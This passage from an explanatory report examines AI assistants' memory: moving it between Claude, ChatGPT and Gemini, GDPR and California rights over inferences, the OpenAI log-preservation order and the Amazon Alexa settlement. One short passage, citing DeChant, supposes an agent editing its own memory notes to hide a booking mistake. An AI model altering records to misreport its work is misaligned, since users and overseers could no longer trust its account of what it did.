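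Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the shorter route. The user pastes a prompt from Anthropic into the old assistant to request every stored memory, with dates where available and in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries. Google's *Make the switch* describes a similar method, in which the old app generates a summary of the user's preferences and the user copies it into Gemini.

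Both methods depend on the old assistant giving a full answer. Anthropic's prompt ends with a request to confirm that the list is complete, but the model that confirms it is the same one that wrote it. The new assistant may then lose some of what it receives. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Claude would probably be more likely to remember Ruth's preferred report format than her epilepsy. She might welcome that omission, but it would matter if she asked Claude about a medicine.

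These losses compound for people who change assistants often. If the old assistant lists 80% of what it holds and the new one keeps 80% of that, 64% of the facts carry over. After three such moves, about 26% of the original facts would remain, though the new assistants would have learned others.

The list also loses its history, because entries arrive without links to the original chats and keep their dates only if the old assistant supplies them. If someone had planted a note recommending a clinic's website, Ruth would have pasted it in herself, and the new assistant would have good reason to treat it as hers. Anthropic suggests customising the prompt to exclude sensitive information. Reading the reply before pasting it would be even better, because this may be the only time she looks through the whole list.

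The longer route is to move the conversations themselves. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download a chat history from ChatGPT or Claude as a .zip file and upload it to Gemini. Users can upload up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes. In April 2026 Google offered these imports only to adults with personal accounts, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

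This route loses much less but creates more copies. If Ruth moves from ChatGPT to Gemini using both methods, her diagnosis could be in seven places, up from two.

| Where the diagnosis is | How it got there |
|---|---|
| The original ChatGPT chat | Ruth typed it |
| ChatGPT's memory | ChatGPT derived it from the chat |
| A new ChatGPT chat | ChatGPT listed its memories when she pasted in Google's prompt |
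| The .zip file on her computer | She downloaded her chat history |
| A new Gemini chat | Gemini created it when she imported the list |
| Gemini's memory | Gemini saved details from the list |
| An imported chat in Gemini | She uploaded the .zip file |

If she downloads her history after asking for the list, the .zip file will include that chat too, and Gemini will receive an eighth copy. Deleting her ChatGPT account would not remove the copies in Gemini or on her computer.

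Google lets users delete all the chats from one import together. Uploading another .zip file adds any new conversations and overwrites the ones already imported. This prevents simple duplicates, but if Ruth deleted her diagnosis from Gemini and then uploaded an old .zip file containing it, she would probably restore it. Overwriting might also erase any messages she had added to an imported chat. If an interruption leaves an import incomplete, Google advises deleting it and starting again.

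Moving can also put old conversations to new uses, since Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Ruth may have opted out of training with her old assistant, but that choice does not carry over to Gemini, so she needs to check Gemini's settings before uploading anything.

### When an account ends

People who plan to close an account should export their data first because, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, only active accounts can do so. The user receives a download link by email, which expires after 24 hours and works only while she is signed in. She can request another link, but only while she still has the account. She can't import the file into another personal Claude account, so if she opens a new one, she has to copy her memory across as text and can't transfer the old chats.

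People can lose work accounts without choosing to. Marshall mentions students who lose their university accounts when they graduate. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, only the organisation's primary owner can export data. If Ruth had used her employer's Claude account, she would have had to copy out anything she wanted to keep before changing jobs, and her old employer might still hold the chats after she lost access.

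Death causes the same problem without warning. Marshall lists death among the reasons people lost data, along with hacking and police raids. Relatives can't use the download link unless they can sign in to the dead person's Claude account, and if they do sign in, they will find everything together, including letters the family would treasure and details the dead person had told the assistant not to mention.

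So if Ruth wants her sister to have some of the letters she wrote with the assistant, she should send them to her. One student in Marshall's studies lost her university application essay to a computer virus and got it back because she had emailed it to her cousin.

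## Legal rights to see and erase, and their limits

Companies offer the buttons and exports described so far by choice. People in the European Union also have legal rights over data about themselves, which a company must honour even if its settings have no button for them. These rights come from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. It binds any controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it covers American companies that offer services to people in the EU.

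### Seeing, correcting and taking away

If Ruth lives in Dublin, Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask a company whether it holds personal data about her and demand a copy. The company must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it expects to keep it, and, if the data didn't come from her, whatever it knows about the source. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a copy means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, so a memory summary that leaves things out isn't enough. The company may hold back parts that would harm other people's rights, such as private details about Ruth's manager, but it can't refuse her everything for this reason.

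Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected. If a rewrite had turned "cannot work nights" into "prefers not to work nights", she could insist on the original. Correction is easy when the data is a line in a database and much harder when it is in a model's weights. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers about the person (suppression), but that would also have hidden accurate information.

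Article 20, on portability, lets Ruth take data to another company in a machine-readable format. It covers only data she "provided", and only where the company processes it by automated means on the basis of her consent or a contract. European regulators' 2017 guidelines count data that a service observes, such as a search history, as "provided", but not what the company infers. Ruth could therefore insist on taking her messages, but probably not the description of her that the assistant composed from them.

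### When a company has to erase

The right to erasure, in Article 17, has conditions. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, sets out six grounds. Ruth needs one of them:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used it.
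- She withdraws her consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- She successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the company to erase it.
- The company collected it from a child using an online service, on the basis of consent.

A company can still refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims.

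Ruth's best ground for erasure depends on the company's legal basis for keeping her data. If the company relies on her consent, as companies often must for health data, she can withdraw that consent. If it treats memory as part of the service she signed up for, she would have to argue that it no longer needs the diagnosis. That should not be difficult, since she mentioned the diagnosis for one email she sent long ago.

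With a formal request, Ruth doesn't have to find each item herself, as she does with a delete button. She can ask the company to erase everything it holds about her epilepsy, and the company then has to search for it. It has a month to respond, or up to three if it tells her that it needs longer. But the legal duty doesn't improve the company's search, which may still miss indirect clues, as the searches in the MemCut tests often did.

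### Is an inference personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data broadly, and a note that repeats what Ruth said clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a conclusion the assistant drew itself also qualifies, such as a guess that she has epilepsy because she has stopped driving and asks about certain tablets. Two Court of Justice rulings support different answers, both under the directive that preceded the GDPR.

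In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal document in which an official had analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that access is meant to let people check that data about them is accurate, which they can't do with a legal analysis.

In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his script. This time the court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It said the definition covers opinions and assessments if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect.

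An assistant's description of its user is very probably personal data, because it is much more like an examiner's comments than a legal analysis. *YS* might still matter for the model's reasoning. If the assistant stored its reasoning about whether a night bus suits someone with epilepsy, the company could argue that Ruth is entitled to the fact about her health but not the reasoning.

The right to see an inference doesn't guarantee the right to change it. The court said in *Nowak* that an exam candidate can't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and wrong answers accurately show what the candidate knew that day. By the same logic, Ruth's old message that she can't drive remains an accurate record of what she typed, even after her doctor lets her drive again. But a memory entry that the assistant uses to plan her trips has a different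 purpose, so it should be true now.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that these rulings leave people with too little control over what organisations conclude about them. They were concerned that the law examines personal data much more closely than the conclusions drawn from it. They proposed a new right covering inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. The organisation would have to explain in advance why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference and why its method is reliable, and the person could challenge the result.

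They were thinking of cases such as a bank predicting whether someone will repay a loan. The proposal fits an assistant less well, because Ruth can usually tell whether a statement about her is true, and the products let her correct it. Her difficulty is finding out that the inference exists, and for that she needs Article 15 more than a new right.

Inferences can also make ordinary data sensitive. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation, so the name gets the stronger protection the GDPR gives to special categories of data. Ruth's questions about bus routes and tablets might count as health data by the same reasoning. The table gives a likely reading of her rights for three kinds of record.

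| Record | See it | Correct it | Erase it, with a valid ground | Take it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her message about the diagnosis | Yes | Little to correct, since it is what she typed | Yes | Yes |
| A saved note repeating what she said | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| A conclusion the assistant drew about her health | Very probably | Yes, if facts can prove it wrong; disputed for opinions | Very probably | Not on the regulators' reading |

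### How organisations handle requests

During 2025, 32 regulators examined how organisations respond to erasure requests. They contacted 7,943 controllers and got answers from 764. Almost two-thirds of the regulators rated compliance as "average". The sample is weak evidence about AI companies, because more than 300 of the answers came from public administration and most respondents had received no requests in the previous two years. But several of the problems the regulators found also arise when people try to clear an assistant's memory.

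Some organisations could not locate all the data. One assumed that requests did not cover emails, and others asked people to specify which data they meant. The EDPB also found controllers that confused closing an account with erasure, so they removed the profile or app but kept the data behind it. It praised organisations that let people request access first to find out what an erasure would cover. This would let Ruth inspect her data before deleting it.

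Half the regulators raised concerns about back-ups. Many organisations had no procedure for them and waited for a newer back-up to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a back-up is sometimes unwise, but an organisation should then keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the data. An AI assistant's list should identify each deleted record by number, because the wording of a request can contain the fact the user wanted erased.

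Many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it, which the GDPR allows if nobody can identify the person afterwards. The regulators found that some only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. This matters for assistants because OpenAI and Google both keep some chats after separating them from the user's account. Even without her account name, Ruth's chat contains her manager's name, her hours and her diagnosis, so a colleague would recognise her immediately.

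### Proposed changes to the Regulation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU starts to deliver its simplification agenda for digital*, the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and let organisations refuse, or charge for, access requests not made for data protection purposes. At present people need not give a reason. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues requested their ChatGPT data to give it to researchers. Under the proposal, a company might have argued that this was not a data protection purpose.

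The new definition would make identifiability depend on who holds the data. A chat might be personal data for OpenAI but not for a contractor who can't tell whose it is. The change would hardly affect Ruth's memory entries, since they belong to her account, but she could lose rights over de-identified copies held by others. Europe's data protection authorities opposed the change in February 2026, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*.

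Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification* explains that the proposal would also let companies process sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, subject to conditions. A leaked draft had suggested limiting special protection to data that "directly reveals" something like a health condition. That would have left Ruth's bus routes without that protection, but the Commission dropped the idea.

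On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a campaign site.

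### California

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but California has had a broad privacy law since 2020. It gives residents the right to know what a larger business has collected about them, to have it deleted and, since 2023, to have it corrected. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend that by another 45.

California's law is clearer than the GDPR about inferences, because its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences a business uses to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to know extends to inferences the business generated itself. The right to delete, however, covers information the business collected "from the consumer". A Californian could therefore have a right to see the assistant's conclusion about her health but a weaker claim to have it deleted. Since 2025 the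 definition of personal information has also covered AI systems that can output such information, which may bring some model weights within the law.

### The deleted chats OpenAI had to keep

Other people's lawsuits can also override legal rights to erasure. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging copyright infringement. The newspaper and other publishers wanted chat logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, expressly including those it would delete because a user had asked or because a privacy law required it.

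The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or developers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing, so the customers who paid most for control over their data kept that control. When ordinary users deleted a chat, OpenAI still stored it in a separate system.

In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected on 3 June that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed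 it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. The inference is reasonable for some users, but the order also made OpenAI keep the chats of people in Ruth's position, most of whom have nothing to do with newspaper articles.

The two sides then negotiated an end to the general preservation duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

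The exemption depends on where a request came from. Suppose Ruth had deleted her chat on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July, but the order required the company to keep it. That duty would have ended in the autumn if she had held the conversation in Dublin. If she had been in a hotel in Boston, the chat would have stayed in the preserved data, and the October order sets no date for deleting that data.

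OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes this data as dating from April to September 2025. The range probably begins in April because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still within their 30-day deletion window when the order arrived in May. OpenAI added in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could access the data and that the company was not handing it over to anyone at that time.

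OpenAI also had to produce chats that users had not deleted. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld orders for 20 million de-identified logs, out of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the judge considered that the size of the sample, the de-identification and a protective order gave users enough privacy.

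If OpenAI held 20 billion logs, each of a single chat, and drew the sample at random, any one chat would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in it. A single chat about Ruth's epilepsy would therefore probably be left out, but a person with 1,000 stored chats would have about a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that the publishers also alleged OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats before the lawsuit began. OpenAI rejects the accusations and, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026), cites the protection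 of its users. A company can face complaints from users if it keeps their deleted chats, and from its opponents in court if it erases them. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question.

The case did not settle whether Article 17 allowed the company to keep Europeans' deleted chats under the New York court's order. The article lets a company refuse erasure to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or member-state law, so the order did not qualify. The exception for legal claims might have applied, though it is hard to see why a copyright claim would need every deleted chat in Europe. The New York court did not have to resolve the conflict because the October agreement released the European data from the order.

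### The transcripts Amazon kept

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, saves each spoken request as a recording and a written transcript. On 31 May 2023, the US Department of Justice filed a *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* against Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The complaint alleged that until mid-2019, when a user asked for a deletion, Amazon deleted only the recording and kept the transcript, which it used to improve its products. The text and the play button both disappeared from the user's screen, so the transcript seemed to be gone too.

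The government made a similar allegation about the location data of Alexa app users. Amazon stored copies of the data in secondary places, and deletion requests did not remove them. It noticed the problem in February 2018 and wrongly believed it had fixed it that October. It took corrective action in September 2019 but kept finding errors until early 2022.

According to the complaint, consumers had "no way of determining whether Amazon has fully satisfied their deletion requests". This helped support the claim that the practice was unfair as well as deceptive, because people can't avoid a harm without being able to detect it.

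Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true. The US Department of Justice announced the final order in July 2023, with a civil penalty of $25 million, equal to about 35 minutes of the $380 billion annual revenue given in the complaint. The order's other terms probably matter more. Amazon must delete recordings, transcripts and locations when users ask, explain its retention practices, and delete data from children's profiles left unused for 18 months unless a parent objects. It also had to set up a privacy programme for location data and run it for 20 years.

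The complaint describes an early form of assistant memory, a feature called "Remember This" and later "Notes", which saved "memories" that children asked Alexa to keep. The government listed these memories among the data Amazon collected, but its account of failed deletions concerns recordings, transcripts and locations.

### Notes that outlive their source

In this report, a recording is a source record and its transcript is a derived record. Under the Alexa order (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*, 2023), deleting one means deleting both. The order puts inferences, predictions and trained models in a separate category called "Data Products". Once Amazon has processed a deletion, it can't use the deleted data to create or improve a Data Product, but it can keep using any it created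 earlier.

If the same rule applied to Ruth's assistant, the company would have to delete her chat and could draw no new conclusions from it, but it could keep any conclusion it had already stored. The order binds only Amazon, and other courts don't have to follow a settlement. Still, regulators who were pursuing a company over deletion accepted a remedy that left existing conclusions in place.

American law on deceptive practices also depends heavily on what a company has promised. Amazon got into trouble partly because it told people they could delete their recordings. Anthropic tells users that memory entries remain after they delete a chat, so a charge of deception would be hard to sustain, even if a diagnosis mentioned in the deleted chat is still in memory.

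Under the GDPR, a company can't avoid erasing data by openly refusing to. But Article 17 doesn't specify how far a request to erase one record extends to others made from it. The article applies to information about a person, so its effect can be the opposite of Ohrimenko's strict definition of deletion. An erasure request about Ruth's epilepsy would not cover the Lisbon packing list, which would be deleted under the strict definition. If her questions about bus routes reveal her health, the request might cover them, although they would be kept under the strict definition.

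The right to erasure is even harder to apply to summaries and trained models. If one paragraph of a summary combines Ruth's diagnosis with twelve other conversations, the company could delete the paragraph or rewrite it without the diagnosis, and Article 17 doesn't specify which. For models, the EDPB advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should examine each case. If someone could extract Ruth's diagnosis from the weights, she would have a strong argument that the right to erasure applies there too, but the company might have no reliable way to remove the diagnosis without retraining the model.

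## The argument for user control, and objections to it

Even in Dublin, Ruth may have to send a formal request and wait a month for information that a better memory page could show her at once. Whether companies ought to build that page depends on what they owe their users. The case for user control has four premises:

1. An assistant's memory is a collection of the user's personal information.
2. A person can manage a collection only if they can find and inspect what is in it.
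3. The assistant adds to the collection and rewrites it without the user doing anything.
4. Traces of deleted items can go on affecting the assistant's replies or exposing the user.

Therefore, providers owe users a complete view of what they store, a stable way of re-finding it, and deletion that reaches derived records.

The argument needs another premise to get from its factual premises to its conclusion about what someone ought to do. A plausible one is that anyone who keeps another person's information on that person's behalf owes them the means to manage it. People already expect this of an accountant, who may file every receipt without asking but must show the client the books. Providers have also come close to promising it. The Columbia Journalism Review found the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation about memory.

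Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, gives a reason for user control that doesn't depend on promises. Users know their own circumstances better than a developer can, and they can judge a list of memories without understanding training data or model weights. Joshi therefore expects control over memory to reduce assistants' failures in general, although it would need other safeguards too.

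### Whose collection is it?

The provider can object that the collection is partly its own, because its software wrote the description of Ruth and its machines store it. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove imagines selling one of his books on eBay to a celebrity. The sale is an event in both their lives, so both have a claim to the information about it. Solove points out that companies can say the same about their dealings with customers.

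But the argument doesn't need Ruth to own the collection, only that the collection is about her and that the assistant uses it in dealing with her. A patient can have a right to read a doctor's notes about them even though the clinic may own the notes. In a study that Solove describes, doctors gave patients their notes without waiting for a request. About three-quarters of the doctors reported none of the effects they had feared, and no doctor stopped sharing notes when the study ended.

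Memories about other people are a harder problem. Showing Ruth what the assistant knows about her manager does the manager little harm, because it mostly returns what she typed, but showing her the memories of a device that observes everyone in a house could do more. The computer scientist Chad DeChant warns in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) that someone could use a household robot's memories to spy on the people they live with. Giving the robot's owner a complete view would make this easier, so the duty to provide one is weaker when the memory records people who aren't using the device.

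Deletion can also conflict with other people's interests. Solove illustrates this with the board game Clue, in which players identify a murderer by elimination. Suppose a company's records mark Colonel Mustard as guilty and all the other characters as innocent. If Mustard has his record deleted, people can still infer his guilt from the other records. If the company then deletes the records of the others' innocence too, they become suspects again and have good reason to complain.

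Something similar could happen to Ruth. Her sister might ask the same company's assistant to arrange lifts to a wedding, and it might note that everyone in the family except Ruth can drive. The company could protect Ruth only by damaging her sister's notes. It seems fairer for the duty to delete derived records to cover only Ruth's own account, even though this leaves a clue to her condition in her sister's.

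### Do people want to manage it?

People seldom sort through their own files, so they may ignore a complete list of memories too. Xu and colleagues asked the 15 people who tested Fence to deal with information they didn't want an assistant to remember. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory page by themselves. Seven told the assistant to forget the information, a method that failed in most of the tests described earlier.

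Solove made the broadest version of this objection in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), arguing that privacy law relies too much on people weighing the harms and benefits of each use of their data. Too many organisations hold the data for anyone to deal with each one separately, and much of the harm comes from combining pieces that look harmless alone. The benefit of sharing something is usually immediate, while the risk is vague and in the future.

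In the later article, Solove describes privacy rights as an "endless burden of chores". He cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year. He adds that when people don't exercise their rights, some commentators conclude that they don't care about privacy.

The problem of numbers is much smaller here because Ruth uses only one or two assistants. Adopting the argument's conclusion would also remove chores. If deletion reached derived records, the nine steps she needed to clear her diagnosis out of ChatGPT might shrink to a request and a confirmation. The provider would do most of the work, which fits Solove's view that the law should put more duties on organisations and rely less on individuals.

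A complete view can be useful even to someone who rarely opens it. Ruth had no reason to inspect her assistant's memory until she changed jobs, when she needed all of it. Researchers and regulators can also check a full list against what a company has promised. Susser (2019) similarly argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that privacy disclosures are valuable even if the frameworks that treat them as a basis for consent are not.

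Solove's point about judgement is harder to answer. A full list would show Ruth her questions about tablets and bus routes, but it wouldn't tell her that together they reveal her epilepsy. The company might also use the list as an excuse, saying she could have deleted anything she disliked. But if regulators banned assistants from remembering health information, she would lose warnings about medicines. Solove recognises that protecting people by restricting their choices takes away the freedom that consent was meant to respect. He recommends accepting that people can manage their privacy only selectively, and adding more rules about what organisations may do.

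The second premise is also too strong, because people can manage things by setting a rule, without looking at every item. An email user doesn't read each message that the spam filter removes. But rules need inspecting too. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes telling an AI research tool to find only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool left it out. The only sign was that colleagues kept sending papers the tool should have found. So Ruth may not need to read every memory, but she does need to see the rules that determine what the assistant keeps and uses.

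### Does software do it better?

Automatic upkeep has advantages. OpenAI's dreaming keeps facts more current than the old lists, and most of the notes that Dash and colleagues studied were faithful to the conversation. Some people also enjoy being remembered without having to ask. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) quotes a user interviewed about AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or role-play: "If he can remember on his own, I feel more immersed." A companion that asked permission before saving each detail would spoil that immersion.

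All of this is consistent with the premise that assistants change the collection by themselves, and it gives a reason to welcome those changes. An assistant can also maintain the collection well while letting users inspect it. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a memory system that gives every fact a readable category and a rule for how long to keep it. Users can see why a fact has lasted or faded, correct its category and change how long it stays. The software does the routine work without anyone having to approve each entry.

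Software that serves users well may also serve its owner's interests. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring ways to put advertising on their chatbots. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Axios that without strong privacy protections the incentive to make money from what assistants know "will be hard to resist". A provider that earned money from advertising might keep a diagnosis for reasons unrelated to helping Ruth, and she would have trouble noticing this from a partial summary.

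A complete list of what an assistant remembers still wouldn't give users full control over what it does, because the assistant might not act on what the list contained. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time. It saved several entries recording this preference but still didn't follow it reliably.

### DeChant's stricter rule

DeChant proposed rules for memory in January 2025, a few months before OpenAI introduced the first version of dreaming. The paper concerns AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and their records of what they have done. DeChant recommends four principles:

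- People should be able to understand the memories, either by reading them or through accurate summaries and answers.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- The system should store memories in a form that users can separate cleanly from the rest of it.
- The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

The first two are close to the complete view and the deletion proposed in the argument for user control. Storing memories separately makes deletion practical, and an assistant that keeps them as text in a database already does this. DeChant acknowledges that a system that has to store its memories separately may not be able to use them in all the ways people do, because human memories seem to be spread across many parts of the brain.

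The ban on editing, which dreaming plainly violates, goes further than the argument for user control. DeChant worries that an agent rewarded for its reported performance could improve the report instead of the performance. An assistant that booked Ruth on the wrong flight, for example, could change its note of which flight she had asked for. The ban would also make re-finding easier, because an entry she remembered as "cannot work nights" would still contain those words.

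But a store that the assistant can't edit will fill up with outdated facts, which is the problem dreaming was designed to solve. One compromise is to let the assistant add a dated correction below an old entry without changing the original. Ruth could then see what had changed, but she would have a longer record to clear out later, and a thief would have more to read.

DeChant notes a tension between letting users change an agent's memories and preventing the agent from changing them itself. This becomes a practical problem when a user types "forget my diagnosis", because the assistant would be editing its own memory on the user's behalf. Separate software could carry out the deletion once the user had confirmed it, so that the assistant would only be passing on the request.

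### What complete deletion costs

The experiments leave little doubt that traces of deleted items can remain. The stronger objection is that removing every trace destroys too much. Under Ohrimenko's strict definition, Ruth would lose her Lisbon packing list, and people who use AI companions could lose far more. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* had been attached to the same role-play character for six or seven years. In a long role-play, each reply builds on earlier ones, so deleting one early message and everything derived from it could erase most of the story.

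How much a user loses depends on how much the memories were helping. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers written with and without access to a user's memories. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and judged the rest about the same. When the model was instructed to use memories aggressively, they preferred the answer without memory in 49.3%.

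These percentages don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers selected comparisons in which memory made a substantial difference to the answer. The result also varied by model. With ordinary instructions, people more often preferred GPT's and Claude's answers with memory, but Gemini's without it.

Illingworth gives another example, from an Anthropic report on two AI models playing the video game Pokémon Red. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four badges. The second model may simply have been better at the game, but keeping more files clearly doesn't guarantee better results.

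None of this shows what Ruth would lose from a particular deletion. Her epilepsy is irrelevant to most of her questions but very important to a few. Even if memory brings little benefit on average, it could let the assistant warn her about a dangerous medicine. She can judge better than the provider whether the added privacy is worth losing that warning, so it makes sense to read the duty as a duty to offer thorough deletion, and to let her keep any derived records she still wants.

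### Who else could read a complete list?

Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, praises Gemini's new memory summary for showing what the assistant remembers in a single window. A thief or a jealous partner who got into the account could see the same information just as easily. Xu and colleagues designed Fence partly with such intruders in mind, including friends who gain access to a user's account.

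An incomplete summary offers weak protection, because anyone who gets into the account can search the old chats for "epilepsy" or ask the assistant what it has stored. Someone who suspects that Ruth is ill can find the diagnosis more easily than Ruth, who has forgotten the chat. However, a snoop with no particular suspicion wouldn't know what to look for, just as Ruth doesn't when she inspects the store, and a complete list would show the diagnosis to both of them.

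Asking for a password or fingerprint before showing the full list would stop someone who picked up an unlocked phone. It wouldn't stop a partner who knows the password, and the only real protection against that partner is to keep less in the account.

### Remedies that ask less of the user

Several proposals would reduce how much Ruth has to manage. Some work by default, while others give her a simpler choice to make.

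| Remedy | Which premise it answers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry by default | Traces remain after deletion (4): fewer records last long enough to leave any | Old chats and facts the user may want later |
| Not storing sensitive categories | The assistant adds things unasked (3): some subjects stay out of memory | Personal advice on those subjects, and harmless material that the filter catches |
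| Memory confined to a project | The assistant adds things unasked (3): what it saves stays in one part of the user's life | Useful connections between projects |
| A store held by the user | The collection is the user's (1), who can inspect it with tools of their own (2) | The provider's upkeep, backups and convenience |
| A preview before deletion | Traces remain after deletion (4): the user sees them and chooses | The user's time, and storage for a log of what came from what |

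Expiry requires the least effort. An 18-month limit like Google's would leave Ruth with about 1,640 chats after five years instead of nearly 5,500. If Fence identifies a conversation as sensitive, it deletes the conversation after 24 hours, unless the user extends this to three days or a week. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed in China asked for a similar "timed deletion function".

Choosing how long to keep a fact is difficult because some of the most sensitive facts are also the most lasting. In an example from *Fortunate Recall*, a meeting at 3pm is time-sensitive, while the user's ADHD is part of a core identity that is always relevant. The same system would presumably treat Ruth's epilepsy as core identity too. That would help with advice about medicines, but the system would then keep the diagnosis longer than almost anything else.

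A ban on sensitive categories would deal with this directly if the software could recognise them. Xu and colleagues tested four language models on 1,300 messages that three researchers had labelled. Qwen3.5-9B, the model Fence uses, found 82% of the labels that most of the researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it gave were correct. If Ruth mentioned her epilepsy in five chats, and the filter had an independent 82% chance of catching each mention, it would catch all five only about 36% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94% of the labels, the most of any model tested, which would raise that chance to about 75%.

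The filter can also catch too much. One participant pointed out that a story about a character's traumatic past might count as sensitive, although its author would want the assistant to remember it. Fence excludes whole conversations, so one remark could keep months of unrelated work out of memory. It also didn't clearly reduce mental effort. Participants' median rating of effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

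Confining memory to a project keeps information available where it is useful. Joshi wants to be able to tell an assistant to recall health conversations only when asked for health advice, and never for work. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate workspaces, with new conversations starting outside all of them. This would suit many people, but it might not suit Ruth, who disclosed her epilepsy while writing to her manager. If that chat belonged to her work project, the diagnosis could appear in other work emails and be missing when she asked about a medicine. Separate projects also wouldn't protect her from a thief, who could open each one.

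If Ruth kept the store herself, on her own computer or with a service she chose, she could search it with any software she liked and keep it when she changed assistants. Part of the technology exists. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI systems to tools such as calendars and file storage, and New America, a think tank, describes it as a way for memory to move between apps. But the assistant's provider would still receive whatever the model read during a conversation, and might keep it in the chat history. Ruth would also have to look after the store, and Marshall's studies suggest that she would probably neglect the backups.

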